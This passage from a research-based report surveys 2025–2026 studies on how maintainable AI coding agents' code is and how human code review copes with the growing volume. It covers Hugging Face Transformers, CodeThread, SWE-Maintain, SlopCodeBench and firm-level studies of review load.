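Since version 5, the team has issued minor releases every week instead of every five weeks so that users get new models sooner, but this also gives users more updates to check. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the project's announcements, lists four changes marked as breaking in version 5.21.0 on 26 October. One required no action from users, but another required some to rewrite their instructions for splitting a model across processors. The release also stopped vLLM, a widely used program for running models,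 from loading certain custom code. The maintainers fixed this three days later and apologised.

### Contributions from coding agents

The modular system reduced the code in each new model, but coding agents have since increased the number of pull requests. Hugging Face's *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) estimates that Transformers received about 44 AI-written pull requests a month in the third quarter of 2025 and 167 in April 2026. The team used a language model to sort 772 of these by title and description, and found that about 42% were for new features and 39% for fixing defects. Many were wrong or incomplete, but they often clustered around real problems, such as faults in the code that splits text into tokens.

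The library's design probably made the flood of pull requests worse in at least one case. A maintainer asked for a routine change that affected many model files, and 39 contributors each submitted a nearly identical pull request for a different file. One combined pull request could have replaced them all. If the code had been in a shared module, the contributors would have had much less work to divide up.

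In an experiment, Hugging Face had agents merge hundreds of the waiting changes into a separate copy of the library. Three small models then got exactly the same scores on three benchmarks as they had with the original. This is weak evidence that the changes were safe, because three models can't exercise the code for 400 architectures, and two of the nine scores were already zero and could not have fallen. Hugging Face accepts that the changes may have affected code the benchmarks never ran. It concludes that such tools can group and combine pull requests, but people still have to review the results.

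The project has tightened its rules on coding agents. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *Contribute to Transformers* asked new users not to submit pull requests written purely by agents, but allowed them to use agents for drafting. The guide now asks first-time contributors not to use coding agents for pull requests at all, and warns that maintainers will probably close without review any that appear to be agent-written. Other contributors may use AI if they disclose it, run the relevant tests and review every changed line themselves. The guide explains that someone who only passes on an agent's work adds nothing, because the maintainers could have run the agent themselves.

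Agents may also be poorly suited to a library with unusual conventions. Cuenca complains that they miss unwritten rules about how parts of the code work together and try to adopt "best practices". Moving repeated code into a shared function is good practice in most codebases, but a Transformers maintainer would often have to reject it. Hugging Face (2025) had already written instructions for agents in June 2025. The recorded edits to that file include "repeatedly underlining 'WRITE LESS, ROBOT'", and one of its instructions is to prefer the modular style.

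Agents have been more useful when experts guided them. Cuenca describes an experiment in which his colleague Niels Rogge used an agent to add models in hours instead of days. Rogge gave the agent about ten prompts per model, and it also had the written instructions and the modular system to work with. The project also uses a language model to write its release notes, which Cuenca considers more complete and less biased than the ones people wrote. Someone still needs to check them. In Releasebot's copy of the notes for version 5.21.0, the address of one link is a sentence explaining that no blog post exists.

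## Whether code written by AI agents is harder to maintain, 2025–2026

The maintainers of Transformers can close an agent's pull request without reading it. But once a team merges one, somebody has to build on that code, often another agent. To test whether agents' code is harder to build on, researchers give an agent the same task on two versions of a codebase, one with earlier changes by people and one with earlier changes by an agent, and compare how often it succeeds.

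### The CodeThread experiment

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison, using a method called CodeThread. The study took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, which are collections of past changes to real projects. Each task has a written request and tests that check the result.

For each task, the researchers deleted the bodies of the functions involved but left their names and inputs. An agent rewrote the missing code from a detailed description. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the project's existing tests and did not already complete the task. The agent then carried out the task twice, once on the developers' original code and once on the agent's version, so the two runs differed only in who had written the starting code.

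Four models took part, each building on its own code. All four produced a usable first version for 406 of the tasks. The table shows the percentage-point change in their success rate when they built on agent code instead of human code. The last row comes from converting the published percentages back into numbers of tasks.

| Benchmark | Shared tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
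|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The success rate fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points, and by about 5.5 points on average across all the tasks and models. Two of the four exceptions are on FeatBench, which had so few shared tasks that Claude's gain of 6.2 points represents a single task. The other two are GPT-5's and are harder to dismiss. Patel and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's success rate had less room to fall on those two benchmarks because it was already lower than the other models' with human code. But GPT-5 solved 187 of the 406 total tasks with either kind of code, so how much building on agent code lowers the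 success rate may depend heavily on the model.

The researchers ran each combination only once, so luck may have affected the results. The two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 64% of these, and only on its own code in 36%. If authorship made no difference, the split should have been roughly even.

They then looked for features of the code that could predict which version would do better. Four standard measures of the first change's complexity and length did not predict this. The odds that the agent would fail only on its own code were 1.83 times as high if its first version had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. The agent was also more likely to fail only on its own code if its second change was longer than the one it made to the human code, or if the task was easy for other models.

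Suppose the document loader in the training program stops with an error when a file is missing, but an agent's version returns an empty batch instead. Both versions pass the tests because no test covers a missing file. An agent later asked to list missing files in a report may write code that relies on an error the new loader never raises. A complexity score would not show the difference, since both versions are short and simple.

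These differences explain only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues used a language model to examine 262 failures in which the agent's first version differed in substance from the human one. The difference usually remained after the second change, but the model traced the failing test to it in only 21% of cases.

The experiment also leaves out much of what earlier programmers meant by maintainability. The agent received fixed function names and step-by-step instructions, so it had almost no chance to choose bad module boundaries. The tests for the second task came from the project's real history, so code that handled errors in a different but defensible way may have failed them. An agent always made the second change, so the results don't show whether people would find the code harder to work with.

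### Debt in the code or tests left failing

An agent's earlier change can cause problems later because the code is hard to build on or because it contains an unnoticed error. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python repositories. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from their own. Five coding systems, each run with two newer models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

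Agents completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own work, a drop almost the same as CodeThread's average. All ten combinations of system and model did worse. Luck is unlikely to explain the drop, because on the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction.

The table uses a stricter definition of success, in which the tests for all earlier changes must pass as well.

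| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The agent's own code was as good a starting point as the developers' code when it passed every earlier test. Pan and colleagues therefore conclude that the debt agents leave behind is mainly failing tests. The 1.9% in the middle row partly reflects the scoring, which counts an inherited failure against the agent until the agent fixes it. But these agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 points less often, so the old mistakes made the new work harder.

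One agent, for example, had to make a program that reads lists of file changes accept them as a string. The agent split the text into lines in a way that lost the line endings, and failed the tests. On its next task, which was similar, it copied the faulty method and failed again when it started from its own code, but succeeded when it started from the developers' code.

The agents in SWE-Maintain could not see the tests they were failing. In most projects, the tests for a merged change are in the codebase, so an agent that runs them would discover the problem immediately. SWE-Maintain therefore probably overstates how often failures go unrepaired in a well-tested project, though it may be realistic for behaviour that has no tests.

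The finding that passing code carries no penalty also has limits. For the new task alone, the difference was −1.4 points (95% confidence interval −4.0 to +1.1), so a modest penalty is still possible. The repositories were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and the typical developer change altered 17 lines.

Pan and colleagues advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping tests passing rather than by reviewing agents' code for style or structural drift. One of their own examples is a reason for caution. An agent had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The library's developer had solved this by redefining an outdated name and listing the accepted number types once for the whole module, but the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. The agent's code passed the tests for this change and the next, but 8 of 10 tests failed when the project added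 code that relied on both of the developer's definitions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the added code was written for the developer's version, but a reviewer who knew the module could have asked for the wider fix at the start.

The two experiments seem to disagree, because CodeThread also kept only code that passed existing tests but still found a gap. The most likely explanation is that SWE-Maintain's tests were a stricter check, since they targeted the behaviour the agent had just changed. A project's general tests may barely cover a particular function. SWE-Maintain also left out pure refactoring, where CodeThread's average fall was about 8 points, compared with 4 for fixing bugs. Both experiments suggest that unnoticed changes in behaviour did more harm than complicated code.

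### Problems in real repositories

Experiments can control who wrote the code, but they can't show what teams merge and keep. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined about 302,600 commits from 6,299 public GitHub repositories. Each commit carried an explicit record that one of five AI coding tools had helped write it. The researchers used software that flags suspicious code to check the files before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new only if it was on a line the commit had changed.

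The share of commits that introduced at least one problem ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. About 89% of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables or code that silently ignores every error. Another 6% could make a program fail, and 5% were security risks. The software found no problems in about nine commits in ten. The remaining 27,677 commits introduced all 484,366 problems, an average of 17.5 each.

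In one case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in a test script for Intel's depth cameras but never defined the constant. The script could not run properly until a maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21% for problems less than three months old and 23% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers remove most problems early or not at all, although the older commits came from a different mix of tools and projects. Liu and colleagues also report that the number of surviving problems had passed 100,000 by February 2026, but the number of AI-written commits was rising steeply, so the total would have grown even if the quality of those commits had stayed the same.

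These figures cannot show that AI-written code is worse than human code. Liu and colleagues did not include a human comparison group because developers often use AI without leaving a record, which would have made the group unreliable. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems the software had flagged, they found that about 86% were real. The software also cannot detect a weak module boundary, which may make code harder to maintain than a hundred unused variables would.

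Such software also often misses duplicated logic. An agent that needs to format a date may write a new function because it hasn't found the existing one. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a project for building AI agents. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers that represents what it does, then scored each pull request by the closest match between a new function and an existing one. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and people's 0.153, although conventional measures of complexity showed little difference.

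The ratio needs careful interpretation because a pull request that adds many functions has more chances of containing one close match, and a high score indicates only similarity, which may be harmless. The Transformers library repeats code on purpose, but it marks the copies so that a tool can keep them in sync. An agent's accidental copy has no such marker, so a programmer who fixes the original may never learn that the copy exists.

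Huang and colleagues also argue that reviewers overlook this duplication. They ran an emotion classifier on review comments from a larger set of 3,858 pull requests and found less anger and disgust, and more neutral comments, in reviews of agents' work. This is weak evidence that reviewers failed to object, because a reviewer can calmly ask for a duplicate function to be deleted. The researchers also did not check whether the pull requests with the most duplication drew complaints about it.

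### Longer sequences of changes

Parnas and Lehman wrote about programs that people change for years. The closest experiment so far is *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which an agent writes a small program from scratch and then extends it several times without knowing what it will have to add next. One of the 36 problems starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later steps add two more languages, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and then three further languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the tool at the start will have a lot to rewrite.

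Unlike CodeThread, this gives the agent real design decisions, because the instructions specify only what the program must do. Orlanski and colleagues then measure "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function has a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the weight of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total weight.

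Suppose a program has four functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 5. Each has a weight of 5 × √25 = 25, and none is above the threshold, so erosion is zero. An agent then adds features by expanding one function to 100 lines and a complexity of 15. That function now has a weight of 15 × √100 = 150, and the other three have a total weight of 75, so erosion is 150/225, or 67%. If the agent had put the new logic into separate small functions, erosion would still be zero.

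Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs. In one run, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the steps. An early mistake counts again at every later step, which lowers that figure. It passed the main tests at 67% of steps.

The researchers compared the agents' programs with 473 human-led Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the repositories, and it rose in 53% of the repositories. They also report that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' programs, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Each step of the benchmark adds a whole feature to a young program, while the human figures come from commits sampled from projects that were often large and mature.

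When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The prompts mostly lowered the starting level of erosion and did not stop it from rising later, although GPT-5.4's code improved over the course of its runs.

It is less clear that rising erosion makes the next change harder. In CodeThread, complexity did not predict which version of the code would cause trouble. SlopCodeBench can't test whether erosion has this effect, because it never gives an agent a tidy version of the same program at the same step. The average cost of a step more than doubled from the start to the end of a problem, but a larger program with more features would probably cost more to extend even if its code were excellent.

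*SWE-CI* (2026) describes a benchmark that starts from real repositories and treats maintainability as the ability to keep passing tests as the code changes. According to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), which reuses the benchmark's data, the agents receive an old version of a project and must make it pass tests from a later version. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes requirements, and another edits the code. The rounds continue until the tests pass or the agents reach a limit. The public release has 226 tasks.

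*SWE-CI* tested 20 models from eight providers and found that they had particular trouble with regressions, changes that break something that used to work. This fits SWE-Maintain's finding about inherited failures. But SWE-CI follows a single path through each task, so it can't separate the effect of an agent's earlier edits from the difficulty of later edits.

### Whether small losses accumulate

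It is tempting to take a loss of five or six points after one change and conclude that a codebase will be unworkable after a hundred. Whether that follows depends on how fast a team removes problems and how often old problems cause new ones. A simple model makes this clearer:

problems next month = problems now × (1 − *r* + *c*) + *a*

Here *a* is the number of new problems that arrive each month regardless of the state of the code, *r* is the share of existing problems the team removes, and *c* is the number of further problems each existing one causes.

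| New problems per month, *a* | Removed, *r* | Caused by old problems, *c* | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0 | Levels off at 500 |
| 200 | 20% | 0 | Levels off at 1,000 |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | Levels off at 1,000 |
| 100 | 20% | 30% | Grows without limit |

These numbers are invented, but they show that steadily adding flawed changes does not by itself ruin a codebase. Losses compound without limit only if old problems cause new ones faster than the team removes them.

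There is some evidence that old problems cause new ones, as when the agent copied its own faulty way of splitting text. In SWE-Maintain, the penalty for starting from the agent's own code grew from 4.0 points at the second change, when the agent had inherited one of its own changes, to 7.2 at the third, when it had inherited two. Simple addition would explain this increase, since two changes that each added 4 points would produce a penalty of 8. Pan and colleagues describe the increase as compounding, but two steps are too few to establish a trend.

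Evidence from real projects is also mixed. Orlanski and colleagues compared commits before and after January 2024 in 321 of their repositories and found that erosion was higher afterwards in 59% of them. The median rise was only 0.014, and some of it may be due to ordinary ageing. Liu and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of 807 repositories that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Development sped up for a while and then returned to its earlier pace, but the code remained more complex.

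Agents can also remove problems. In the GitHub data, AI-written commits fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a small net reduction. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. This would make sense if agents are good at repetitive tidying and weaker at judging how a whole program behaves.

SlopCodeBench gave its agents little opportunity to clean up their code, because every step required new features and none was devoted only to improving structure. Belady and Lehman expected human programs to decay under the same conditions, and Cunningham's team avoided such decay by rewriting code as they learned more. A fairer test of long-run decay would give agents regular time for refactoring and then measure whether later changes became easier.

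Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to study change over many releases, but have published only the design. They will ask agents to redo fixes that people made before 2021, drawn from 450 open-source projects, and compare how technical debt would have grown. To do this, they will add up the difference that each fix makes and apply the total to the project's real history. This could show that agents add debt faster than people, but not whether the debt compounds, because each agent will start from the developers' code rather than from code containing its own earlier fixes.

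### Newer models and mergeable changes

By December 2026, newer models had replaced the four tested in CodeThread. SWE-Maintain tested more recent models and found a similar average loss, so the effect did not disappear with the next generation. SlopCodeBench suggests that progress is uneven. Average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7.

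*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because these agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

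The AI company Cognition built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that this is a harder test than writing correct code, which models can already do. In the updated version described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on a real problem from an open-source project. Its change must pass hidden tests and meet criteria written by the project's maintainers, which cover correct behaviour, avoiding regressions, clean style and following the project's conventions.

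Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest result in Anthropic's comparison. Cognition chose difficult tasks, and current models still fall well short of what maintainers want on them. The score cannot be compared with METR's figure because the tasks and grading differ.

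A maintainer who approves a change is also predicting that later work can build on it. That prediction draws on knowledge that complexity scores don't include, such as whether the change belongs in a particular module. FrontierCode grades one change at a time and does not check what happens when somebody builds on it. CodeThread does check this, but it uses older models and judges the results only by tests. A team could combine the two approaches by taking agent-written changes that its maintainers had approved, assigning the same follow-up task on those and on human-written versions, and counting the failures in each group. If people did some of the tasks, the team would also learn whether agent-written code is harder for them to understand, which none of these experiments measured.

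## Human review as the volume of code grows, 2025–2026

A maintainer needs time to judge whether later work can build on a change, and coding agents increase the number of changes without increasing the number of maintainers.

### Why delay rises before capacity runs out

Suppose a reviewer can clear 10 changes a day, or one every 48 minutes. As an illustration, assume that changes arrive at random times and that some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from submission to approval, in working days, is

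time = 1 / (changes she can review per day − changes that arrive per day)

| Changes arriving per day | Share of her day spent reviewing | Average time to approval | Average number of open changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

Going from 8 arriving changes to 9.5 adds 19% to the reviewer's work but makes the average delay four times as long, even though she still has some free time. She can't save that time for later, so idle hours on Monday morning don't help her when eight changes arrive that afternoon. She soon clears the backlog if she has plenty of slack, but with very little, another busy afternoon usually comes before she catches up.

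Revisions add to the load because each revised change comes back to her for another review. If 8 new changes arrive each day and 15% of her reviews end in a request for revision, she has about 9.4 reviews to do a day. A change then spends an average of two days with her, not counting the time its author takes to revise it. At 20%, she has 10 reviews to do a day and the queue grows without limit.

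Real teams can reduce these delays by sharing the queue among several people and putting off other work when it gets long. But once more changes arrive than a team can review, it has to add reviewers, read faster, merge some changes unread or turn some away. The engineer in the earlier example kept up by spending six minutes on each change. Her queue would have stayed short, so a short delay is not evidence of careful review.

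### Longer reviews at several hundred firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists, provides the broadest evidence on how companies have responded. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records cover code activity on GitHub, tasks tracked in Jira, calendars, and the use of AI coding tools. Jellyfish has a commercial interest in the subject, but it checked the paper only for confidential information.

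Firms adopted the tools at different times, so early adopters could be compared with firms that had not yet adopted them. For example, one firm might adopt coding agents in March and another in September. If pull requests rise by 40% at the first firm between those months and by 10% at the second, the estimated effect of the agents is roughly the difference, 30 percentage points. This works only if pull requests would otherwise have grown at similar rates at both firms. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and trials delay some firms more than others for reasons that probably have little to do with their growth. The comparison could still mislead if firms tended to change something else, such as their targets, when they adopted agents.

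The August 2026 version of the paper separates agents from earlier AI assistants, which suggest code as an engineer works. Assistants increased lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects. Woodruff's blog post *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises a version dated 14 November, which has newer data and higher estimates.

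| After a firm adopts coding agents | August version | November version, as reported by Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | January 2021 to March 2026 | January 2021 to August 2026 |
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Workers | About 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Recorded events | About 300 million | 445 million |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed Jira tasks | Small rise, not significant | +13.7%, borderline |

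In both versions, firms wrote much more code but completed only slightly more work. The August version found no change in the expected time per task, which is evidence against the explanation that tasks had become larger. The size of the gap is less certain. The August estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks, but the November estimate is 13.7%. The August limit was therefore out of date within months, though this doesn't show that the calculation was wrong, because the November version covers five more months and a different set of firms.

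Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to review. In the August version, reviews took longer, involved more comments, and more often led to revisions after firms adopted agents. According to Woodruff, the November version estimates that the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, the active part of the review took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%.

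Some of the 58.5% increase in review time was probably time spent waiting for authors to revise their code or for reviewers to return to it. If reviewers had spent 58.5% more time reading each change, and there were 35.7% more pull requests, their total work would have more than doubled, but the paper's estimate of review labour rose by only 43.4%.

The 43.4% rise in review labour is encouraging for oversight. Lines of code rose by 44%, so firms appear to have increased review about as fast as code. They did this largely by moving people's time from coding to review, since labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. The August version also found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, and its estimates ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. These figures all have margins of error, so the close match between review labour and code may be partly luck.

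Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams faced with a large volume of code approve it without much thought and ship more failures as a result. After reading the November version, he withdrew both claims about the typical firm. He now says review works as a safeguard but is under heavy load. He also suspects that firms paying to analyse their engineers' work are more disciplined than most, which would make the sample look better than the industry as a whole.

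### What bug reports leave out

Woodruff's view changed partly because bug reports per developer did not rise significantly in the November data, and the estimate was a small fall. A sharp drop in quality would probably have led customers or testers to report more bugs.

Bug reports are a poor measure of outages, though. A misspelt button and a fault that stops every customer from paying may each produce one report. Woodruff notes that the paper has no data on incidents. In one of its 21 interviews, an engineer described outages caused by AI-generated commits. The engineer's company now requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. One interview can't show how common such outages are, but it describes a kind of harm that the main data would miss.

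Bug reports also provide almost no evidence of whether a team understands its code. If a module works but nobody on the team can explain it, nobody has a reason to file a report. The problem would appear only when someone had to change the module, perhaps years later.

The reviewers' knowledge of the code is better evidence. In the November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Bacchelli and Bird found that most programmers at Microsoft thought such reviewers gave different and usually deeper feedback. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments.

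The need for reviewers who know the code also limits how fast a firm can expand review. A new engineer can approve changes in the first week but will not know what assumptions the rest of a module relies on. Engineers have traditionally learned much of this by writing code, which they now do less. The supply of knowledgeable reviewers should not shrink if reviewing agents' code teaches engineers as much as writing code did. Otherwise, the 82.8% may partly reflect knowledge gained before agents arrived.

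### How gains shrink between writing and release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 individual developers, rather than firms, using public GitHub activity and internal records from Microsoft, which sells one of the tools in the study. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They chose matches from the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the year of adoption may have been using it privately.

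The table shows activity after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools. It combines the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The last figure excludes agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate these agents' effect on releases because such agents can't release software directly. The gains also shrink from code to release for agents that work alongside a developer, which increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

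Demirer and colleagues attribute this to stages that still depend on people, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. A simple version of their model shows the effect:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1, so output is also 1. The equal weights are invented for this example, but the powers of −3 match the estimated elasticity. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by nearly 26%, and 26% is the limit however much code is added. More human effort, or tools that make that effort more productive, would raise the limit.

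Review can explain only part of this pattern, because the largest drop comes before anyone submits the code. The multiple is 17.3 for lines of code, 2.5 for pull requests and 1.3 for releases. Developers may write more code for the same purpose, discard much of it or put more into each pull request. If all the extra lines ended up in pull requests, the average pull request would be about seven times as long, and counting pull requests would badly understate how much reviewers had to read.

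Releases also vary in size, so a team that releases a new version every month may keep that schedule but add twice as many features. Demirer and colleagues looked for other signs of useful output in four app marketplaces and found a moderate rise in new apps, but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. They could not measure software quality directly, and their data leaves out programs that companies write for their own use. The study is good evidence that people limit how much finished software AI produces, but it can't show how carefully they review that software.

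### A company that moved review to machines

Slow review limits software output, which gives managers a reason to speed it up. Woodruff reports a simulation from the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper. In the simulation, if review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Firms could speed up review by making smaller changes and improving tests, or by letting more changes through without human approval. Woodruff points out that both would shorten the time to approval, so a manager who watched only that figure could not tell them apart.

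*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that largely took the second route. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. But only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

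The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became shallower. The share of pull requests that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

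Percentages don't show the full change, because the total number of pull requests was growing so quickly. This table applies them to the 310 pull requests that the company handled in April 2026 for every 100 in early 2025. The numbers are approximate.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
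| Total | 100 | 310 |

People at the company were commenting on more pull requests than ever, but the number merged without any human review was about nine times what it had been. A team can't see this from the number of reviews or the hours spent on them, so it also needs to count the pull requests that nobody reviewed.

The company did not see a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. He and his colleagues consider this evidence reassuring but limited, because these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems. The company also decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and may have used AI more for safe changes.

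This can happen in the same company as the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found, because the time to approval covers only changes that somebody approves. It can rise while more changes go through without human approval. He and colleagues found signs of both. After allowing for author, month and size, they found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge and drew about 9% more human comments. Because these pull requests didn't need more rounds of revision than others, the researchers suspect that much of the delay came from limited review capacity.

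The company is also unusual because it gave engineers AI tools without a spending limit and publicly set a target for merged pull requests. A reviewer who held up a change to question its design therefore also slowed progress towards the target. Chen and Stratton's figures are averages across hundreds of firms, many of which probably had no such target. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside any target for output.

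### Conflicting figures from public projects

Public repositories provide more pull requests to study, but less reliable evidence of who has read them. AIDev, a dataset used by several research teams, contains more than 930,000 pull requests by five coding agents. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) analysed the 33,596 pull requests from repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. They found visible human participation in the review of only 15.9% of them.

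Duma and colleagues also found that, in repositories with pull requests from both people and AI, people took part in review about equally often whoever had written the code. The earlier figure is therefore weaker evidence that human review is disappearing than it first appears.

| | Agents, all popular repositories | Agents, repositories with both kinds | People, repositories with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
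| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review with some human participation | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The low overall figure therefore depends heavily on which repositories the agents worked in. The study also covers a single period, so it can't show a decline. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) dates these pull requests to between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025, before much of the growth at the firms above.

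Duma and colleagues found that about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests in the shared repositories were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% of those on people's pull requests. Someone might give such an instruction after reading every line or after seeing only that a check had failed. The researchers caution that their results are not definitive evidence of reduced oversight, partly because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

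The author listed on a pull request can be misleading. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit changes through the account of the developer who launched them, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*. That developer may have studied the code carefully before submitting it, but GitHub would record them as the author and show no reviewer.

Researchers who define human review differently can reach very different totals. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) started with 11,048 completed pull requests from AIDev, in repositories with at least 500 stars. It removed 1,249 that had only bot reviews and treated the other 89% as human-reviewed. The choice of repositories and the exclusion of open pull requests explain part of the gap between 16% and 89%. Neither number is a reliable estimate of how much agent-written code people have read.

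Many changes without human review are never merged, and the missing review also matters less in those cases. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined AIDev pull requests that had received review comments. Of those with comments only from AI reviewers, 45% were merged, compared with 68% of those with comments only from people. The gap might mean that AI comments are less useful, or that people comment mainly on changes they already want.

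Agarwal and colleagues avoided that problem by counting only merged pull requests, which they tracked over time in a different dataset. The share of agents' merged pull requests without human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for people's pull requests, which had stayed steady. Review coverage on public GitHub therefore appears to have improved while it fell at the company that He and colleagues studied. Agarwal and colleagues warn, however, that these figures include reviews by the person who launched the agent. That person was the only human reviewer for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while the comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%.

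### Whether reviewers become less careful

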